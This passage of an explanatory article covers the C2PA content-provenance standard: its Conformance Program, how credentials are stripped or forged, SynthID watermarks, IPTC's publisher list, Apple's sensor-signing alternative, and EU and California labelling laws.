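C2PA does not appear to have publicly answered the UMBC analysis. The July guidance, published eleven weeks after the paper, doesn't mention it. But the researchers report that version 2.3 of C2PA's specification and Google's Pixel 10 Pro both adopted some of their suggestions, though the companion paper doesn't identify which ones. Version 2.3 predates the paper, so C2PA presumably learned of the findings before they were public. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addresses none of the team's remaining concerns.

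The researchers call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That advice is hard to dispute for legal evidence, because the other side has a strong motive to look for a replaced time stamp or a revoked certificate. A newsroom has more room for judgment, because it can call the photographer, ask for the original file and run a revocation check itself.

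## Who has joined, and does this make provenance of AI-generated media more credible?

By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed the Conformance Program, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, according to the latest C2PA figures, published in its July 2026 guidance for buyers. OpenAI is on the list, so a validator can now reliably identify a ChatGPT picture that still has its credential. But anyone can remove the credential by taking a screenshot, and in a test by Microsoft researchers, only one of five large platforms displayed it automatically. The program therefore does little to expose people who pass off AI-generated media as real. It may eventually do more for people who need to prove that a photograph is genuine.

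### Listed products and other supporters

Many products write Content Credentials without having passed the program. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Marketplace*, a directory of both sorts, puts a check mark next to the conforming ones. The best-known participants are:

- AI generators: OpenAI has a listing. Google adds C2PA metadata to pictures from its Nano Banana Pro model, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, and its cloud documentation on C2PA credentials also names its Veo video and Lyria music models.
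- Phones and cameras: the Pixel 10's camera app has a listing. Canon, Leica, Nikon and Sony have released cameras that support the standard.
- Editing software: Google Photos supports credentials, and Adobe and Canva both sign pictures.
- Validators: Adobe's Inspect, ProofMode and Verifieddit have listings.
- CAs: DigiCert, Google and SSL.com are on the C2PA Trust List.

A product that advertises C2PA support may not have a listing, so a buyer has to look it up in the Conformance Explorer, C2PA's public search page.

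News coverage often blurs the difference between membership and conformance. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* described OpenAI in May 2026 as joining the standard and its Steering Committee, but OpenAI had been on the committee since at least September 2024. The new step, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, was that it had become a "Conforming Generator Product". The Next Web article also reports that C2PA has more than 6,000 members and affiliates. That number matches the membership that *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports for the Content Authenticity Initiative, which doesn't require a product assessment to join.

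Meta joined C2PA's Steering Committee, which C2PA presented as a gain in transparency for people who use Meta's apps. However, Meta does not appear to have a listed product.

### What a trusted "AI-generated" label establishes

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street. OpenAI's servers generate it, attach a statement that AI made it, and sign the record. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, shows that a check of such a file returns the verdict "trusted", the company's name, the model and the time of generation. An editor who gets this result knows that OpenAI's system signed the file and that the picture hasn't changed since.

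The editor also has good reason to believe the statement, which is unusual for a Content Credential. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains that when a company generates and signs a picture in its own data centre, the user never controls the software that writes the record, and the people who run the servers want the system to work properly. Microsoft sells cloud services and so benefits from this conclusion, but the reasoning applies to any company that keeps its signing system out of its users' control.

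Few people would want to forge a "made with AI" label, but someone could use one to discredit a real photograph, which Young and colleagues call a "reversal" attack. For example, an attacker could upload a photograph of a flood to an AI tool and erase a trivial detail, such as a leaf on the pavement. The tool truthfully records that AI modified the picture. If a platform reduces this record to "made with AI", viewers will think the flood never happened. Young and colleagues recommend showing the edited region and a thumbnail of the original so that viewers can judge whether the change matters.

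The larger problem is that credentials can be removed. C2PA's guidance warns publishers not to take screenshots of their AI images or export them through tools that delete metadata, because both can destroy the credential. A dishonest publisher can do either on purpose. Labeling also depends on the generator's maker, and The Next Web points out that many makers of AI tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards. People can also run open-source models on their own computers without adding any label.

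### Does the program add more to a camera's claim?

A forger who wants an AI picture to look real can remove its AI label in seconds, while a photographer who wants a real picture to be believed has good reason to keep its credential. If viewers came to expect a camera credential on news photographs, the forger would have to get one by stealing a key or tricking a camera. The program tries to make both difficult, so by this argument it adds more credibility to camera credentials than to AI labels.

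Young and colleagues agree that camera credentials are valuable. They write that the priority must be "certifying reality itself", and that only a digital signature on the original gives trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake. Similarly, Nobuyoshi Kodera (2026), writing about a Tokyo provenance conference for the Japanese news site ITmedia, says that people first expected C2PA to expose fakes, but that its role is now shifting to proving that footage is real.

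However, the Microsoft report also shows that cameras are much harder to secure, because a camera's owner can attack the device at leisure, whereas a ChatGPT user has no physical access to OpenAI's servers. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence results unless it has a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. They consider current phones fairly manageable, because Android and iOS can isolate an app from the phone's owner and report whether the expected software is running. Personal computers are the hardest to secure, since the owner normally has full control of the software.

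Even phones, which the Microsoft report considers relatively manageable, may be harder to manage than it suggests. Seven months after the report, Buchanan published an AI-generated picture with a genuine credential from a Pixel phone.

The argument is therefore right about where certification could help most, but the program doesn't yet deliver that benefit reliably. AI labels added by a company's servers are dependable but easy to remove. Camera credentials are worth keeping, but a viewer can't rely on one alone when someone had a strong motive to fake it. Young and colleagues want validators to distinguish strongly protected signatures from weakly protected ones, and say that C2PA had no guidance on how to display the difference. Without such guidance, each platform will choose its own method or show nothing.

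### How many credentials reach viewers?

IPTC, the news-industry standards body, runs a crawler called Metawatch that collects pictures from websites and checks their metadata. On 1 July 2026 it found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website, and without them the share is about 0.16%.

The count had risen from four images in May, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend. The named sites are mostly news outlets, in countries from Mauritania to Nepal, so the count is weak evidence about social media. It also doesn't separate pictures that had a credential removed from those that never had one.

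OpenAI signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. No camera maker was among the signers. Some of the edited pictures may have started as signed photographs, but this sample contains no direct evidence of the camera credentials that could help journalism most.

Two of the 15 manifests failed validation, one because its certificate had expired and the other because the picture had changed after signing. IPTC says the usual cause of such a change is a content delivery network, a service that stores copies of a website's files around the world and often recompresses pictures to save data. A credential can therefore fail validation without anyone trying to deceive.

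Young and colleagues looked at what happens on social platforms. They made one picture with Microsoft Designer in February 2026, with Content Credentials applied, and shared it on five platforms:

| Platform | What viewers saw |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | The Content Credentials icon, displayed automatically |
| Facebook | An AI label, after the user chose to add one |
| Instagram | An AI label, after the user chose to add one |
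| TikTok | An AI label, after the user chose to disclose |
| YouTube | An AI label, after the user chose to add one |

A label that depends on the uploader's honesty doesn't work when the uploader is dishonest. But this was only one picture, and the examples don't show whether the four other platforms deleted the credential or just didn't display it. YouTube does act on some credentials. C2PA names YouTube and LinkedIn as platforms that display them, and Buchanan got YouTube to label a forged video as captured with a camera.

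As OpenAI says, conformance gives platforms a trusted way to read, preserve and pass on its credentials, but a generator's listing doesn't oblige any platform to do so. What happens to a file after signing is now a bigger weakness for AI labels than the signature itself.

### Should people distrust a file without a credential?

C2PA advises people to treat files with missing credentials "cautiously". In the Metawatch sample, this advice would apply to 6,830 of 6,845 pictures.

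For an unknown picture in 2026, C2PA's advice is close to useless because a missing credential is such weak evidence of a fake. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is fake, real pictures carry credentials at the rate Metawatch found, and fakes never do, which is the most favourable case for the advice. Finding no credential raises the chance of a fake from 50% to about 50.1%. If half of all real pictures carried credentials, the chance would rise to 67%, so the advice could become useful one day.

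Being suspicious of a picture because it lacks credentials makes more sense when the source is known. If a broadcaster signed every picture it published, an unsigned picture with the broadcaster's logo would be suspicious. This doesn't apply when a source signs only some of its content. The UK government began a trial of C2PA credentials in October 2026 on only some of its digital content, so a government picture without them may still be genuine.

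Distrust can also hurt people with real evidence. Young and colleagues mention that people who film human rights abuses may have no access to provenance tools. As viewers come to expect credentials, a government can more easily dismiss such a video because it has none.

If platforms label only AI-generated pictures, people wrongly assume that unlabeled pictures are not AI-generated, a mistake called the "implied truth effect". A forger can then make an AI-generated picture seem authentic by removing its label. Google gave this effect as its reason for attaching credentials to all photographs from the Pixel 10's camera app, not just to AI images. It wants people to sort media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made, rather than by whether it is AI-generated.

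Google's approach avoids suggesting that an unlabelled picture is real, but it can lead viewers to treat a lack of proof as a sign that the picture is probably fake. Because so few pictures carry credentials, viewers should not take a missing credential as evidence that a picture is real or fake, unless the supposed source is known to sign everything.

### Watermarks as a backup

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture itself, so deleting the metadata doesn't remove it. The most widely used one is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which makes tiny changes that software can detect. By May 2026, Google had put it on more than 100 billion images and videos, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). When Google extended its SynthID checks to Search and Chrome, 9to5Google reported in *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio* that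 people had used them 50 million times.

OpenAI says images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface now carry both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. The metadata can hold more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. The company says the public checker on its website looks for both signals in images and also accepts audio files and PDFs. The checker looks only for OpenAI's own signals, so a negative result doesn't rule out AI use.

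Watermarks also have weaknesses. Detection is probabilistic, so a detector can miss a real watermark or report one that isn't there. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Someone who works out the watermarking method can also add a watermark to a real photograph. Public detectors make the method easier to work out, because an attacker can repeatedly change a picture and check the result.

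The Microsoft report examines 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. A manifest can be intact, broken or missing, and watermarks and fingerprints each have five possible outcomes. A fingerprint is a number that software computes from a picture's appearance and looks up in a database. Twenty combinations give high confidence. In sixteen of them, the file still has an intact manifest, and the other methods are not essential. In the remaining four, a watermark leads to a stored copy of the manifest, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

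If someone deletes the metadata but leaves the picture data alone, the watermark can restore full confidence. A screenshot creates new picture data, so the hash no longer matches. The watermark may still suggest that the picture came from OpenAI, but it can't prove that nobody has altered the picture since.

### IPTC's publisher list

Readers often care more about who published a file than about which product signed it. IPTC's Verified News Publishers List helps identify the publisher. A news organisation gets a certificate in its own name, and IPTC adds the certificate to the list, which validators can load alongside C2PA's. The list includes the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, the news agency AFP, France Télévisions, Norway's NTB and Ireland's RTÉ.

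IPTC confirms only an organisation's identity and doesn't judge its editorial position. This is useful against a common kind of forgery, the fake news clip with a real broadcaster's logo, because a forger can copy the BBC's logo but can't sign with the BBC's key.

### Apple's rival system

In September 2026, Apple introduced a competing approach for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. In the optional Reference Image mode, the main camera's sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system can change them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs on servers designed so that even Apple can't see the data, then turns the signed data into a viewable picture. The Photos app shows this picture next to the ordinary photo for comparison, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026).

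Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based cameras for adding the record only after software has processed the picture. Buchanan's forgery shows that this objection is sound, and Apple's design addresses it. Apple also warns that C2PA can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a device or a person. The warning is fair for some products but not for the Pixel 10, which uses a new certificate for every picture.

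Apple also handles time differently. The phone fetches a signed time stamp about every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the photo, so the capture must have happened between the two. Researchers have replaced C2PA's time stamps without breaking the signature, but Apple includes both of its time stamps in the signed data, so replacing either one later would break the signature. If the photographer is offline for hours, the gap between the two time stamps would presumably be much longer.

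Sensor signing doesn't stop someone from photographing an AI-generated picture on a screen. Developers raised this objection soon after the launch, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), and also pointed out that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The system relies on Apple's own signature, so viewers have to trust one company instead of C2PA's list of certificate authorities. Apple can revoke fraudulent pictures, but it also judges its own product, much as C2PA's members judge theirs.

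### What the law requires

Two laws could bring credentials or watermarks to far more files. Young and colleagues gave these dates in early 2026:

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI in the EU | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way that makes them detectable |
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI covered by California's law | Include a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool |
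| January 2027 | Large online platforms, under California's law | Detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
| January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California | Offer users the option of hidden provenance data |

The EU requirement comes from the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later deadline for generators already on the market. The Californian law, the AI Transparency Act, requires the hidden disclosure to include the provider's name, the version of the AI system and the date of creation.

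As Young and colleagues describe them, neither law requires a place on C2PA's list. California's law refers only to "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, so a company could comply with a product that has never been through the Conformance Program. Young and colleagues warn that the wording may also cover ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit. If a platform displayed this metadata next to signed credentials, it would look just as reliable as they do.

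California also wants AI disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. A Content Credential alone doesn't fit that description, since a screenshot removes it. The requirement gives companies a reason to add watermarks, although Young and colleagues say no current method can withstand a skilled attacker.

The law's duty on platforms could make the biggest difference to what people see. If the large platforms start keeping and showing provenance data in January 2027, an accurate AI label would no longer depend on the uploader ticking a box. The law would still not help if someone removed the credential before uploading the file.
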